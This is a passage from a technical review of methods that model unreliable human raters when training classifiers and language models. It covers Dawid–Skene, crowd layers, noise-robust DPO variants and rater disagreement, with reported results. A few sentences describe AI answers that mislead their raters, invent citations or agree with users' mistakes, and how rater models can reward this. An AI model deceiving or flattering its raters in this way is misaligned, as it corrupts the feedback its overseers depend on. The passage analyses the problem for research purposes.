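Using items whose class is certain is a better-founded way to break the tie, because the labels on them show directly how the raters behave. Suppose D approves 95% of plainly correct answers and 40% of plainly wrong ones. If D approves 80% of another kind of answer, then (0.80 − 0.40)/(0.95 − 0.40), or about 73%, of all answers of that kind are correct. This calculation assumes that D's error rates on plain cases also apply to the other answers.

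Ibrahim and colleagues proved that minimising the loss can recover both the classifier and the confusion matrices without any penalty. Apart from some technical bounds, their theorem assumes the following:

- For each class, some rater is nearly a specialist, who gives that label to almost all items of the class and to almost no other items.
- For each class, the data include an item whose content makes its class nearly certain.
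- Each rater's error rates depend only on the latent label.
- The items are independent draws from one population, and chance decides which raters label which items.
- The network can closely approximate the right classifier, and there are enough labels for the number of raters, the number of classes and the size of the network.

The errors in the estimated classifier and matrices then have an upper limit, with high probability. The limit falls as labels accumulate and as the specialists and the clearest items come closer to perfect. The class names may still be swapped, as in the Dawid–Skene model.

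The specialists and the clear items prevent uncertainty from being shifted between the network and the raters. Attributing more of the disagreement to the raters would require the network to assign probabilities above 100% to the labels of the clearest items, and attributing more of it to the items would require the specialists' accuracy to exceed 100%.

With many classes, a specialist may be good at recognising one class but very poor at telling the others apart. When answers are only marked correct or incorrect, though, a specialist has to approve almost all correct answers and almost no incorrect ones. The theorem therefore requires at least one rater who is almost never wrong, though the developer need not know which one.

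Ibrahim and colleagues also showed that, with unlimited data, sufficiently varied items can make specialists unnecessary. This requires choosing, among the solutions that fit equally well, the one whose predictions are spread furthest apart. They turned this rule into a penalty of their own.

### Missing identities and single labels

When a data set does not record which rater gave each label, a developer can use a single matrix for all raters, usually called a noise transition matrix. Its entry T(k, l) is the probability that an item of class k received the label l. If raters receive items at random, this matrix is the average of their individual confusion matrices. The ambiguity between uncertain items and unreliable raters remains, and a penalty or items whose class is certain can resolve it in the same way.

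An average matrix doesn't record which rater is more reliable. If one rater is right 95% of the time and another 55%, and each gives half the labels, the average accuracy is 75%. When the two disagree about an item, the average matrix gives their labels equal weight. With separate matrices, the probability that the better rater is right is 94%, if both labels were equally likely beforehand.

Tanno and colleagues used a simulation with photographs from ten classes to measure how much this averaging lowers accuracy. Their four simulated raters were right only 45% of the time on average, and one of them consistently used the wrong names for the classes. When all four labelled every image, a classifier trained with a separate matrix for each rater was right on 81% of test images. Accuracy was 69% with a single matrix and 52% with majority votes and no correction. The simulated raters followed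 the model's assumptions exactly, so the gains with real raters should be smaller.

The same experiment shows that joint training can work with one label per item. The Dawid–Skene model can't compare raters in that case, because no two judge the same item. Joint training instead compares each rater's labels with the network's predictions. If several raters label similar images, the network learns the usual label for such images, and a rater who often departs from it gets a matrix with a higher error rate. With one label per image, a separate matrix for each rater gave 78% accuracy in the simulation, compared with 60% for a single matrix and 36% for the raw labels.

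The gains are smaller with human labels. Herde, Lührs and colleagues (2025), in *crowd-hpo*, used 700 music clips that online workers had sorted into ten genres, and kept one randomly chosen label per clip. About 47% of these labels were wrong. A network trained directly on them misclassified 39.2% of test clips. Tanno and colleagues' method had almost the same error rate, 39.0%, while AnnotMix, which also trains on blends of different items, reduced the error to about 33%.

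### Errors that depend on the item

In the models so far, a rater's error rates depend only on the latent label. This is not quite true of real raters. Raykar and colleagues note that some radiologists are especially good at detecting certain kinds of tumour, and Tanno and colleagues observe that most disagreement arises on difficult cases. An obvious remedy is to let the confusion matrix depend on the item's content, which changes θⱼ(k, l) to θⱼ(k, l, xᵢ).

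Without further restrictions, this change makes it impossible to learn the truth from the labels, because any classifier can fit them perfectly, even one that is always wrong. This happens when every row of each rater's matrix for an item equals the frequencies with which that rater gives each label to such items. For example, if raters approve a certain answer 80% of the time, every row for that answer reads 80% approval and 20% rejection. The predicted label frequencies then match the recorded ones whatever the classifier outputs. The theorem of Ibrahim and colleagues does not apply, because it starts from an equation that assumes error rates are the same for all items of a class.

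The same problem arises in a less artificial case. An answer that 80% of raters approve may be correct, or it may be wrong in a way that most of them miss. Asking a thousand more raters would estimate the approval rate more precisely but would not show whether the answer is correct, even if the raters judge independently. An AI answer that misleads its raters produces this kind of error.

With two labels, one could assume that raters are better than chance on every item. Given enough raters, the majority then reveals the latent label, but the assumption excludes items that mislead most raters. Other methods restrict how errors may vary. Chu and colleagues give each rater a separate confusion matrix and add one that all raters share. A second network estimates how likely each rater is to err in the shared way on each item. For example, most people might label a bird "airplane" if it appears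 tiny against the sky, but make their own individual errors on clearer pictures. An item can therefore affect whether a rater's errors follow the shared pattern or the rater's own, but both patterns are fixed and an item cannot create a new one. Chu and colleagues warn that the method cannot attribute errors correctly if the data do not distinguish the shared pattern from the individual ones.

*Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) instead uses item difficulty. Its joint model first estimates each item's difficulty from the votes, and the network then adjusts the estimate using the item's content. A harder item lowers the chance of a correct label for every rater, so the model cannot represent an item that misleads experts more than novices. Herde and colleagues also tested COINNet, a 2024 method that treats content-dependent errors as outliers. That is reasonable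 when such errors are rare, but less so when a whole class of answers contains the same hidden flaw.

Gold labels give direct evidence about errors of this kind. By checking a random sample of AI answers, a developer can find out how often raters approve wrong answers of each recognisable kind. But the results apply only to answers that resemble the sample, so gold labels on arithmetic provide little evidence about how raters judge legal advice.

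### Results with human raters

Rodrigues and Pereira tested the benefit of modelling raters on LabelMe, a set of 1,000 training photographs of eight kinds of scene, with about 2.5 labels per photograph from a pool of 59 online workers. A classifier trained on majority votes was right on 76.7% of test images. Training on labels inferred with the Dawid–Skene model raised this to 80.8%, and using the crowd layer raised it to 83.2%. Training on the true labels gave 90.0%. The crowd layer thus closed about half the gap between majority votes and true labels, and inferring the labels before training was enough to get most of that improvement.

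Ibrahim and colleagues used the same photographs and got different results. Majority votes gave 79.6%, the crowd layer 81.4%, and the Dawid–Skene labels only 78.3%. The penalty that spreads predictions apart did best, at 85.9%. On the music clips, the penalty also beat majority votes, by 67.1% to 63.4%, but Chu and colleagues' method reached only 60.9%. How much a rater model helps evidently depends on the details of training as well as on the raters.

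The 2026 benchmark compared such methods on six data sets with human labels. The table shows F1 scores (out of 100), which combine the share of each class that a classifier finds with the share of its predictions of that class that are right. Each score is the average of ten runs, and the last column shows the scores from training on gold labels.

| Data set | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene labels | Crowd layer | Chu and colleagues | AnnotMix | Gold labels |
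|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals that look alike | 79.8 | 81.9 | 70.8 | 80.5 | 81.4 | 90.9 |
| Music genres | 63.5 | 67.7 | 64.9 | 67.4 | 69.5 | 78.3 |
| Film reviews | 68.8 | 69.5 | 70.5 | 70.9 | 71.4 | 69.7 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 68.2 | 68.0 | 68.7 | 69.4 | 69.1 | 67.7 |
| Photographs, about 51 labels each | 88.5 | 88.4 | 83.7 | 90.2 | 91.8 | 88.9 |
| Photographs, 3 labels each | 91.4 | 90.5 | 91.7 | 92.7 | 93.1 | 93.3 |

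Training on gold labels beat training on majority votes by the widest margin on the music clips and the animals. AnnotMix closed about 40% of that gap on the music clips. On the animals, no method in the table closed more than a fifth of it, and the crowd layer did much worse than majority votes. The best result on the animals, 82.5, came from a method that estimates item difficulty and trains on easier items first.

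In three of the other sets, even training on gold labels gave almost no improvement over training on majority votes. For example, the majority labels for the photographs with 51 labels were already 99% accurate, yet AnnotMix scored about three points higher than training on gold labels, which better correction of rater errors cannot explain. Training on blends of items probably helps by itself, and a network can learn from the full set of votes which images are ambiguous. Training on the shares of votes, with no rater model, scored 90.9 on those photographs.

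A higher F1 score often came with less reliable probabilities. On the film reviews, the average gap between the classifier's confidence and its accuracy was 0.04 for majority-vote training, 0.08 for AnnotMix and 0.16 for the crowd layer. Across all six data sets, no method was significantly better than majority-vote training on both F1 and this gap. This trade-off is a drawback for developers who want to use the probabilities as a training signal.

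The benchmark did not tune each method's settings, such as the learning rate, and tuning can change the results considerably. Herde and colleagues tried 50 settings for each of 13 methods on 35 versions of five human-labelled data sets. Training on majority votes ranked last on average however they chose the settings, which is the strongest evidence for modelling raters. But in 15 of the 35 versions they had deliberately kept wrong labels wherever they could, so the average ranking probably overstates the advantage of modelling raters on ordinary data. Tuning also changed the order of the other methods. On one set of news articles, the crowd layer fell from first with default settings to fifth after tuning.

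Developers without gold labels have to both train and tune a classifier on noisy labels. Herde and colleagues found that tuning on noisy labels works almost as well as tuning on gold labels, especially when developers average the rankings of settings from several scoring methods. Tuning this way is less safe when raters share a mistake, because the held-out labels contain the same mistake and a classifier that has learned it scores well on them.

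## Rater models in preference data for language models

Raters who help train language models often compare two answers instead of marking one as correct. If the latent label is "A is better" or "B is better", the methods described so far apply unchanged. But a policy in training also produces answers that nobody has compared, so developers usually convert the comparisons into scores.

### From comparisons to scores

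The usual conversion is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It gives each answer a score r, and the difference between two scores determines how often raters should prefer one answer to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = S(r(A) − r(B))

Here S is the logistic function, as before. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1.39 gives 80%, and a gap of 4.6 gives 99%. A reward model learns its scores by minimising −log S(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), summed over all recorded comparisons.

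The model already allows for split votes. When two answers' scores differ by 1.39, one vote in five should go to the lower-scoring answer even if every rater is careful, so a vote against the majority isn't necessarily a mistake.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It relies on a fact about standard RLHF, where training maximises the score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If β is the strength of that penalty and π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y, the best policy is

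π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to one. Solving for the score gives r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. The last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other:

P(A preferred to B) = S(β log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − β log(π(B)/π₀(B)))

DPO adjusts the policy until this formula predicts the recorded choices well. With β = 0.1, the formula predicts an 80% preference for A only if training has raised the odds of A relative to B by a factor of about a million. Small changes can multiply to a factor this large because the probability of a long answer is the product of hundreds of probabilities, one for each word or part of a word.

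### When wrong labels do little harm

Suppose that raters record the opposite of their real preference in a share ε of comparisons, whatever the answers are. If p is the true probability of preferring A, the recorded probability is

p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

With ε = 0.1, a true preference of 0.80 becomes a recorded preference of 0.74. The fitted score gap shrinks from 1.39 to 1.05 but keeps its sign. The same holds for every pair as long as ε is below one half, so with enough data the reward model still scores the better answer higher.

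The main drawback is that training needs more data. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) calculated in *Provably Robust DPO* that a method that corrects for the flips needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as DPO needs with clean labels, where ε is the flip rate. That is about 1.6 times as many at a 10% flip rate and 25 times as many at 40%.

Random flips also compress strong preferences more than weak ones. Suppose raters would reject an answer with dangerous advice 99.9% of the time, a gap of 6.9 points. If 10% of the labels are flipped at random, the gap shrinks to 2.2. The dangerous advice counted five times as much as a feature worth 1.39 points before the flips, but only about twice as much afterwards. If a policy can trade one feature against another, a few minor attractions could then outweigh a serious flaw.

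These calculations assume unlimited data. In practice each comparison often has a single label, and a large model can learn individual wrong labels by heart, so flips do more damage than the formula implies. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a small language model on about 20,000 comparisons after reversing some of the labels at random. They then had a reward model compare its answers with those of a model trained by DPO on the original labels, so that 50% means equally good:

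| Training method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Conservative DPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| Robust DPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| Reliability-weighted DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

### Correcting for a known flip rate

Conservative DPO and robust DPO both use the flip rate, which Luo and colleagues supplied to them. Let L be the ordinary DPO loss for the recorded choice and L′ the loss for the opposite choice. The corrected losses are

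conservative: (1 − ε)L + εL′

robust: ((1 − ε)L − εL′) / (1 − 2ε)

The two formulas differ mainly in a sign, but they have opposite effects. In the example with a true preference of 0.80, the conservative loss gives a fitted preference of 0.69, further from the truth than the 0.74 from uncorrected DPO. This loss makes the policy less confident, which can limit the harm from memorised errors, but it does not correct for the flipped labels. The robust loss subtracts the average contribution of flipped labels and recovers 0.80, but it also strengthens the effect of every label on training, including the wrong ones.

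A third option is to include the flips in the prediction, as the crowd layer does with its matrices. The developer predicts the probability of the recorded choice as (1 − ε)S(gap) + εS(−gap) and trains the model with this prediction. Giving each rater their own ε turns this into Crowd-BT, a method from 2013.

Chowdhury and colleagues trained a model to write positive film reviews from 10,000 comparisons, with 40% of the labels flipped. Robust DPO scored 0.99, the same as training on clean labels, while DPO scored 0.88 and conservative DPO 0.83. Real raters are more likely to disagree about close pairs, but the researchers flipped labels at a known, uniform rate and kept only pairs in which one review was clearly more positive.

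Reliability-weighted DPO does not require the flip rate as an input. It gives each comparison a weight, which stays at 1 unless the policy strongly contradicts the label, and a weight of 0 reverses the label. In the table it did better than training on the original labels at every flip rate. Identifying the flipped labels probably explains only part of this, because it flagged less than a third of them and at least half of its flags were on labels that nobody had flipped. It also beat DPO when there were no added flips, so it may be correcting errors in the original data or preventing the policy from overfitting.

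A single label contains little evidence about whether it is wrong. Suppose the true preference for answer A over answer B is 0.80, 10% of labels are flipped, and the label favors B. Either the rater honestly preferred B, which has probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, or a preference for A was flipped, which has probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The chance that the label was flipped is therefore only 0.08 / 0.26, or 31%. Luo and colleagues prove that identifying every flip from one label per comparison requires score gaps that grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For 20,000 comparisons, the gap would have to be about 10, which corresponds to a true preference of 99.995%.

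### When the flip rate varies

If flip rates differ between raters, a correction that uses the average rate has the same drawback as a single noise transition matrix, because it gives the votes of reliable and unreliable raters equal weight.

If the rate at which raters flip their choices depends on the answers, the policy can learn a false preference. Suppose raters flip 30% of their choices when the better answer is shorter, and none when it is longer. A true preference of 0.80 is then recorded as 0.62 when the better answer is shorter and 0.80 when it is longer. The raters still favour the better answer in both cases, but the fitted reward gaps between better and worse answers are 0.49 and 1.39. A reward model can reproduce these gaps by giving 0.94 points for quality and 0.45 points for being longer. Training on those scores rewards the policy for longer answers even when they are no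 better.

Correcting for the average flip rate does not remove such a bias. Luo and colleagues simulated label flips that depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference, then measured the angle between the fitted and true preference directions. The average angle was 0.59 radians for both DPO and robust DPO, compared with 0.38 for both when flips were random. The robust correction brought the sizes of the scores closer to the truth, but it did not improve the fitted direction in either case.

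An alternative is to estimate a flip rate for each comparison. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) predicts this rate from the lengths of the two answers, how improbable their wording is under the policy, and the gap between the policy's scores for them. Xu and colleagues reason that long or convoluted answers are harder to judge. When the estimated rate exceeds one half, training can reverse the label. The features do not depend on which answer is better, so the flip rate can rise with the difference in length, but the model cannot represent the bias in the example above, where raters go wrong only if the worse answer is longer.

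The problem with content-dependent confusion matrices also arises here. A true preference of 0.80 with a flip rate of 0.6 gives a recorded preference of 0.44, as does a true preference of 0.44 with no flips, so the labels alone are not enough to tell the two cases apart. Xu and colleagues rely on the policy learning the general pattern early in training, before it memorises errors, which helps little if the error is itself a general pattern.

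### Dawid–Skene and DPO combined

When several raters judge each pair, a developer can estimate their reliability from how they agree. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) does this with Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO). The method fits the Dawid–Skene model with three labels: the first answer is better, the second is better, or the two are tied. Each rater has a three-by-three confusion matrix, and the average of its diagonal entries is the rater's reliability.

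RGPO then trains the policy in three steps:

1. Give each comparison its most probable latent label, and drop it if that label is a tie.
2. Ignore the raters who voted for a tie, and calculate each answer's share of the remaining votes, weighted by reliability.
3. Multiply the comparison's DPO loss by ½(1 + tanh(1 − H)), where H is the entropy of the two shares, which is 0 for full agreement and 1 for an even split.

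Suppose two raters, with reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, choose A, a third, with reliability 0.6, chooses B, and a fourth votes for a tie. The shares are 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, and the comparison gets a weight of 0.56. The weighting is mild, since a unanimous comparison gets 0.88 and an evenly split one gets 0.50.

Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on MultiPref, which has 10,461 comparisons from 227 raters, with four judgments per comparison. They trained two models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with DPO and two variants of it, SimPO and IPO. Without RGPO, each method used unweighted votes and also dropped ties. AI judges then compared the trained models' answers with those of older GPT-4 models on two benchmarks. Arena-Hard has 500 difficult requests, and AlpacaEval 2 has 805 more ordinary ones and can adjust for the length of answers. The table shows win rates in percent:

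| Model and method | Arena-Hard, unweighted votes | Arena-Hard, RGPO | AlpacaEval 2 (length-adjusted), unweighted votes | AlpacaEval 2 (length-adjusted), RGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, DPO | 43.7 | 46.6 | 35.6 | 38.3 |
| Llama, SimPO | 36.1 | 37.6 | 60.5 | 63.3 |
| Llama, IPO | 51.9 | 53.1 | 42.0 | 42.9 |
| Qwen, DPO | 78.2 | 77.1 | 50.8 | 52.0 |
| Qwen, SimPO | 82.8 | 85.2 | 73.1 | 80.1 |
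| Qwen, IPO | 81.3 | 80.9 | 54.6 | 55.8 |

The length-adjusted AlpacaEval scores rose in all six cases. On Arena-Hard, four scores rose and two fell. Only two of the Arena-Hard increases were statistically significant (Llama with DPO and Qwen with SimPO).

The 2.9-point gain for Llama with DPO is probably an overestimate. Huang and colleagues reported one random seed, and the gain comes from the best of six settings they tried for a constant that controls how the weights depend on agreement. The Arena-Hard score varied irregularly between 44.3% and 46.6% as the constant changed. All six settings beat ordinary DPO, but their average score was 45.3%, which is 1.6 points above it.

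### How much of the gain comes from filtering

Unweighted votes produced ties in 12% of the MultiPref comparisons, while the Dawid–Skene model inferred ties in 29%. RGPO therefore trained on about 7,400 comparisons instead of 9,200. Huang and colleagues count the reduction of about 19% in training time as another advantage of their method, but the number of comparisons fell by the same proportion.

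They used MultiPref's record of how confident each rater was to test whether dropping doubtful comparisons was enough. Removing the judgments that raters called unsure or random guesses raised Llama's Arena-Hard score from 43.7% to 45.2%, about half of RGPO's gain, but achieved only a fifth of RGPO's gain on AlpacaEval. This filter removed only 1,712 of 41,844 judgments (4%), a much smaller share than RGPO's filter removes. A fairer control would drop as many comparisons as RGPO does, choosing the ones with the closest votes. Without that control, the results don't show how much the estimates of individual reliability contributed.

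Huang and colleagues also removed parts of RGPO one at a time. With the inferred labels but no weights, the Arena-Hard score was 45.4%. With the weights but no Dawid–Skene step, it was 42.5%, lower than the score for ordinary DPO. Most of the gain therefore comes from the Dawid–Skene step, which changes some labels and drops more ties. The experiment does not show how much each of these two effects contributes.

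The reliability estimates also have weaknesses. Most MultiPref raters scored between 0.5 and 0.8, but some fell below 0.4, mainly because they had labelled very few comparisons. A hierarchical model would have moved those estimates toward the average. Huang and colleagues say their scores do not unfairly penalise raters who judged many ambiguous pairs, but the Dawid–Skene model has no term for difficulty and can account for a hard pair only by classing it as a tie.

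The second data set, HelpSteer2, does not record who gave each judgment. Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of judgments as a rater, so they attributed every first judgment to "rater 0". Estimated reliability ranged from 0.48 to 0.70 across positions, which suggests that the order was not random, but one position may still combine many people. The largest gains on this data set came where ordinary training had failed badly. SimPO had reduced Llama's Arena-Hard score from 36.9% to 6.1%, and RGPO raised it to 26.1%, still well below the original score.

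Developers can also improve the labels themselves. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with the plain Bradley–Terry loss on 26 million carefully selected comparisons. Human raters checked a core set using search engines and other tools, and AI judges extended the checks to more data. Their 8-billion-parameter model beat all earlier open reward models on seven benchmarks. Among earlier models built on one 27-billion-parameter base, those with modified losses had done worse on average than the original. Liu and colleagues did not test rater models, but their result is a strong baseline for methods that try to repair poor labels afterwards.

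RGPO measures reliability by agreement with other raters, so a careful rater with unusual views can look unreliable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes weighting raters by their agreement with themselves instead, for example when a question is repeated or its answers are reordered. That would not penalise unusual views, but a rater who always makes the same mistake would get full weight.

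### Generous and severe raters

Some data sets contain scores as well as comparisons, and raters use the scale differently. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, adjusts a reward model's output to each rater:

rating by rater j = αⱼ × reward score + βⱼ + noise

The offset βⱼ is high for a generous rater, and the slope αⱼ is large for a rater who uses more of the scale. Like a hierarchical model, PEBS moves each rater's estimates toward the average of all raters. The rater's own estimate gets the weight τ²/(τ² + V), where τ² is the variance between raters and V is the sampling variance of that estimate. For example, if offsets have a standard deviation of 10 points across raters, and a new rater's offset is estimated at 20 points above the average with a standard error of 10, the weight is one half and the adjusted estimate is 10 points above the average.

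Raj tested this on 1,394 raters from PRISM, a data set of conversations that people scored from 0 to 100. With one adjustment for everybody, the typical error in predicting a rating was 25.5 points. Separate estimates for each rater reduced it to 23.7, and PEBS reduced it to 23.3, 8.6% below the error with the single adjustment. Predictions improved for 72% of raters and got worse for 28%. The method needs at least five ratings from a rater, and with about three it did worse than treating everybody alike.

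PEBS improves predictions of ratings, but not predictions of which answer is better. Applying a positive slope and an offset to a rater's predicted scores never changes how they rank two answers, so the reward model got 68.3% of comparisons right with or without PEBS. Adjusting only the offsets reduced error by 7.5%, and adjusting only the slopes reduced it by 0.7%. The offset cancels when the same rater compares two answers, so most of what PEBS learned has no direct bearing on preferences. The sizes of the scores can still affect reinforcement learning. In one test that Raj reports, training on uncorrected scores collapsed as the policy moved away from its starting point, while training on corrected scores did not.

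PEBS also reduced the error in predicting people's harmfulness ratings by 9.7%. On MultiPref, where raters choose among a few ordered options, the error changed by only 0.5%. In another test that grouped coherence scores by prompt instead of by rater, the adjustment made predictions much worse for reward models built on two of the four language models tested.

### Estimating whether users pay attention

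Chatbots sometimes show users two answers and ask which they prefer. The users know what they wanted, but many may click at random, and the developer cannot insert gold questions into their conversations. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose taking the two answers from different models, one stronger than the other. If attentive users choose the stronger model's answer with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η chooses it with probability

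½ + η(μ − ½)

Here η is 1 for a fully attentive user and 0 for one who clicks at random. If μ is 0.9 and a user picks the stronger model 74% of the time, η is 0.6. The calculation uses no information about the prompts or the answers.

Estimating a user's attentiveness requires knowing μ. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive if μ is 0.6, or clicking mostly at random if μ is 1. Cai and Li suggest having experts label a few dozen comparisons to measure μ. Each user must also label enough comparisons, because chance alone typically moves the observed share by about 15 percentage points with 10 comparisons and by 6 or 7 points with 50.

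They tested the method on 400 simulated users with 50 comparisons each. A reward model made the attentive choices, and random clicks replaced some of them. In three of four settings, training with DPO on the 80% of users who seemed most attentive gave a 64–73% win rate over the untrained model, four to six points higher than training on everyone. In the fourth setting, the gain was one point. When both answers came from the same model, μ was 0.5 and filtering did not improve the win rate, although selecting users by their true attentiveness would have raised it from 59% to 67%.

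The simulated users behaved exactly as the rater model assumes. Real users who ask easy questions may see two equally good answers, choose either, and appear inattentive. Users who prefer the weaker model's answers for a good reason, such as brevity, would also appear inattentive. And if the stronger model's wrong answers sound more convincing, the users who believe those answers will count as the most attentive.

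### Safety remains untested

The experiments on trained policies used a judge or reward model to assess how good the policies' answers were. Huang and colleagues used only the helpfulness ratings in both of their data sets and tested models of at most 8 billion parameters. Raj predicted harm ratings but did not train a policy to be less harmful. Chowdhury and colleagues used a data set about helpful and harmless answers. On this data set, robust DPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 51%, compared with 46% for DPO, but a win rate does not show which harms became rarer.

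None of these studies tested whether a rater model makes a policy invent fewer sources, agree less often with users' mistakes or refuse dangerous requests more often. Such a test would need gold labels for answers that ordinary raters tend to misjudge, and a comparison of policies trained on the same preference data with and without the rater model.

Better helpfulness scores are weak evidence about the outcome. Suppose three of four raters prefer an answer with an invented citation, while the fourth looks up the citation and prefers the other answer. If the four are about equally reliable, RGPO infers that the majority's answer is better and counts the fourth rater's vote as an error. If this happens often, that rater's estimated reliability falls. When nobody looks up the citation, the vote is unanimous and the comparison gets the highest weight in training.

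## When raters disagree without being wrong

In the example of the invented citation, the rater who disagreed with the other three was right. On many other questions, raters can disagree without anyone being wrong. Two people can understand the same joke and still differ on whether it is offensive. But the rater models described so far give each item one latent label and count every departure from it as an error. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, traces a shift from this assumption to models that represent the disagreement.

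### How a rater model can silence a minority

Suppose ten careful raters judge whether AI answers are offensive. Eight share one view of what is offensive, and two share another. The groups agree on half of the answers and give opposite labels on the rest.

A model with one accuracy per rater fits these labels best when the latent label is the view of the eight, which makes the eight 100% accurate and the other two 50% accurate. A rater who is 50% accurate gets zero weight, so the two raters' labels don't affect the result. Full confusion matrices lead to the same outcome if the groups disagree equally often in each direction.

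A simple average would show that 20% of the raters dissented on each contested answer, whereas the rater model gives the majority's label a probability near 100%. It also estimates that the two dissenters are no more accurate than people who click at random, so a developer who dismisses raters with low estimates would dismiss them too. When raters compare answers, the model may instead class a contested pair as a tie, which is one possible reason for the rise in ties under RGPO.

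Two raters who guessed independently would agree on half of the answers, but these two agree on all of them. This violates the model's assumption of conditional independence, and a developer who checks how often pairs of raters agree would notice.

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) simulated this problem with 150 raters, a fifth of them in a minority group, and 500 items with five labels each. Some raters labelled at random part of the time. As the groups disagreed on more items, majority voting, the Dawid–Skene model, MACE and two other rater models still recovered the majority's labels but missed more of the minority's.

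NUTMEG itself changes one assumption of MACE. A rater still either reports the latent label or guesses, but each group has its own latent label for each item:

P(rater j records l on item i) = cⱼ × [1 if l = tᵢ(h), otherwise 0] + (1 − cⱼ) × gⱼ(l)

Here h is the rater's group, tᵢ(h) is that group's latent label for item i, and cⱼ and gⱼ mean the same as in MACE. This model recovered most of both groups' labels. Its estimates of raters' competence correlated with the true values at 0.81, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

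The smaller a minority group of raters is, the more labels each item needs to capture that group's judgments. If the minority makes up 10% of raters and each item gets five labels, about 59% of items have no label from the minority. In the simulations, five labels per item were enough to predict the minority's labels with 92% accuracy when the minority was 30% of raters, but more than 15 were needed when it was 10%. Recruiting more raters from the small group is therefore a better use of money than buying more labels from everyone.

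The developer also has to know which group each rater belongs to, and the model assumes that all members of a group share one view. Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on real ratings, grouping raters by gender, age, race or education. Classifiers trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each group's politeness ratings better than classifiers trained on MACE's labels or on the raw labels. For offensiveness, no method was significantly better than the others. They think that people disagreed within groups as much as between them, for example about whether an encouraging remark that contains a swear word is offensive.

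### What the raters are there to do

Whether the two dissenters' labels should count depends on why the developer asked for them. The table lists the roles Coyne distinguishes and a rater model that fits each.

| Role of the raters | Example | What the latent label stands for | Suitable rater model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | Should a chatbot sound excited or neutral? | What the designers would say | One latent label, checked against the designers' own labels |
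| Evidence of a fact | Is this medication dosage correct? | The truth | One latent label, with separate error rates for each rater |
| Evidence of a community's opinion | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular music? | The share of people who hold each view | A distribution of labels, or one latent label per group |
| Authority to decide | Should an AI say who won the 2020 US election, or decline to answer? | Nothing hidden, since the raters' decision settles the matter | A voting rule that the developer can justify on moral grounds |

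When raters are meant to extend the designers' judgment, they can be wrong just because they disagree with the designers. Coyne's example is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, whose developers wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences. The developers tended to reject applicants for the rating work who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. A Dawid–Skene model without gold labels would be unsuitable here because it would infer the view of most raters, which may not be the designers' view.

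Estimating each rater's error rate makes sense for questions of fact, where one expert can be right and nine others wrong. But if a developer wants to know a community's opinion, an 80–20 split among raters is the information they are looking for. Coyne advises against checking opinion data with gold labels or agreement between raters, because a representative sample should disagree.

If raters have authority, their labels are votes, and weighting them by estimated accuracy would give more voting power to people who agree more often with everyone else. Majority rule might produce the same result as the Dawid–Skene model on a contested answer, but the two dissenters' votes would count in full and could decide the result whenever the other eight were evenly split.

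Developers undermine their own data when they mix these roles, for instance by recruiting a representative sample and then removing people who disagree with the designers. Vague instructions have a similar effect. If raters are asked whether an answer is "harmless", one may report a personal reaction, another the community's likely reaction and a third the company's policy. They are then answering different questions, and no single latent label fits all their answers. Coyne recommends separate procedures for separate qualities, such as accuracy, style and offensiveness.

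### Predicting each rater and choosing a jury

A developer can also avoid assuming a shared latent label by predicting how each rater would label an item. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition with two tasks, predicting the distribution of labels on new items and predicting each rater's label. The three best teams predicted the individual labels first, then pooled those predictions into a distribution. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), who came second overall, gave a language model examples of a rater's earlier labels and had it label new items as that rater would.

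Earlier labels helped the language models much more than demographic facts about the raters did. Those facts made almost no difference to the winning system, though nationality and ethnicity helped one smaller model.

Even so, some raters were hard to predict. On a set of 506 raters who judged whether replies were ironic, the winning system got 28.9% of labels wrong, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the most frequent label. The gains were larger on a set where four raters judged whether one sentence implies another. The best system there reduced errors from 34.5% to 12.4%, but it also used the raters' written explanations of their labels. Every rater in the tests had appeared in the training data, so the competition did not measure how well systems predict new raters.

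Once a system can predict individuals, the developer still has to decide whose predictions to use. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, make this an explicit choice. They used a data set in which 17,280 people had scored social media comments for toxicity from 0 to 4. Their method works as follows:

1. The developer fills twelve seats by description, for example six women and six men, or four seats for people whom a comment targets.
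2. The system draws raters who match the seats and predicts each one's score from the comment, the rater's identity and the rater's groups. The average is that jury's verdict.
3. The system repeats this with many juries of the same composition and reports the median verdict, along with how much the verdicts varied.

Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries with 2.9 times as many non-White members as the juries implicit in the data set. Their choices changed 14% of the classifications. The predictions were off from individual jurors' scores by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a model trained on pooled labels.

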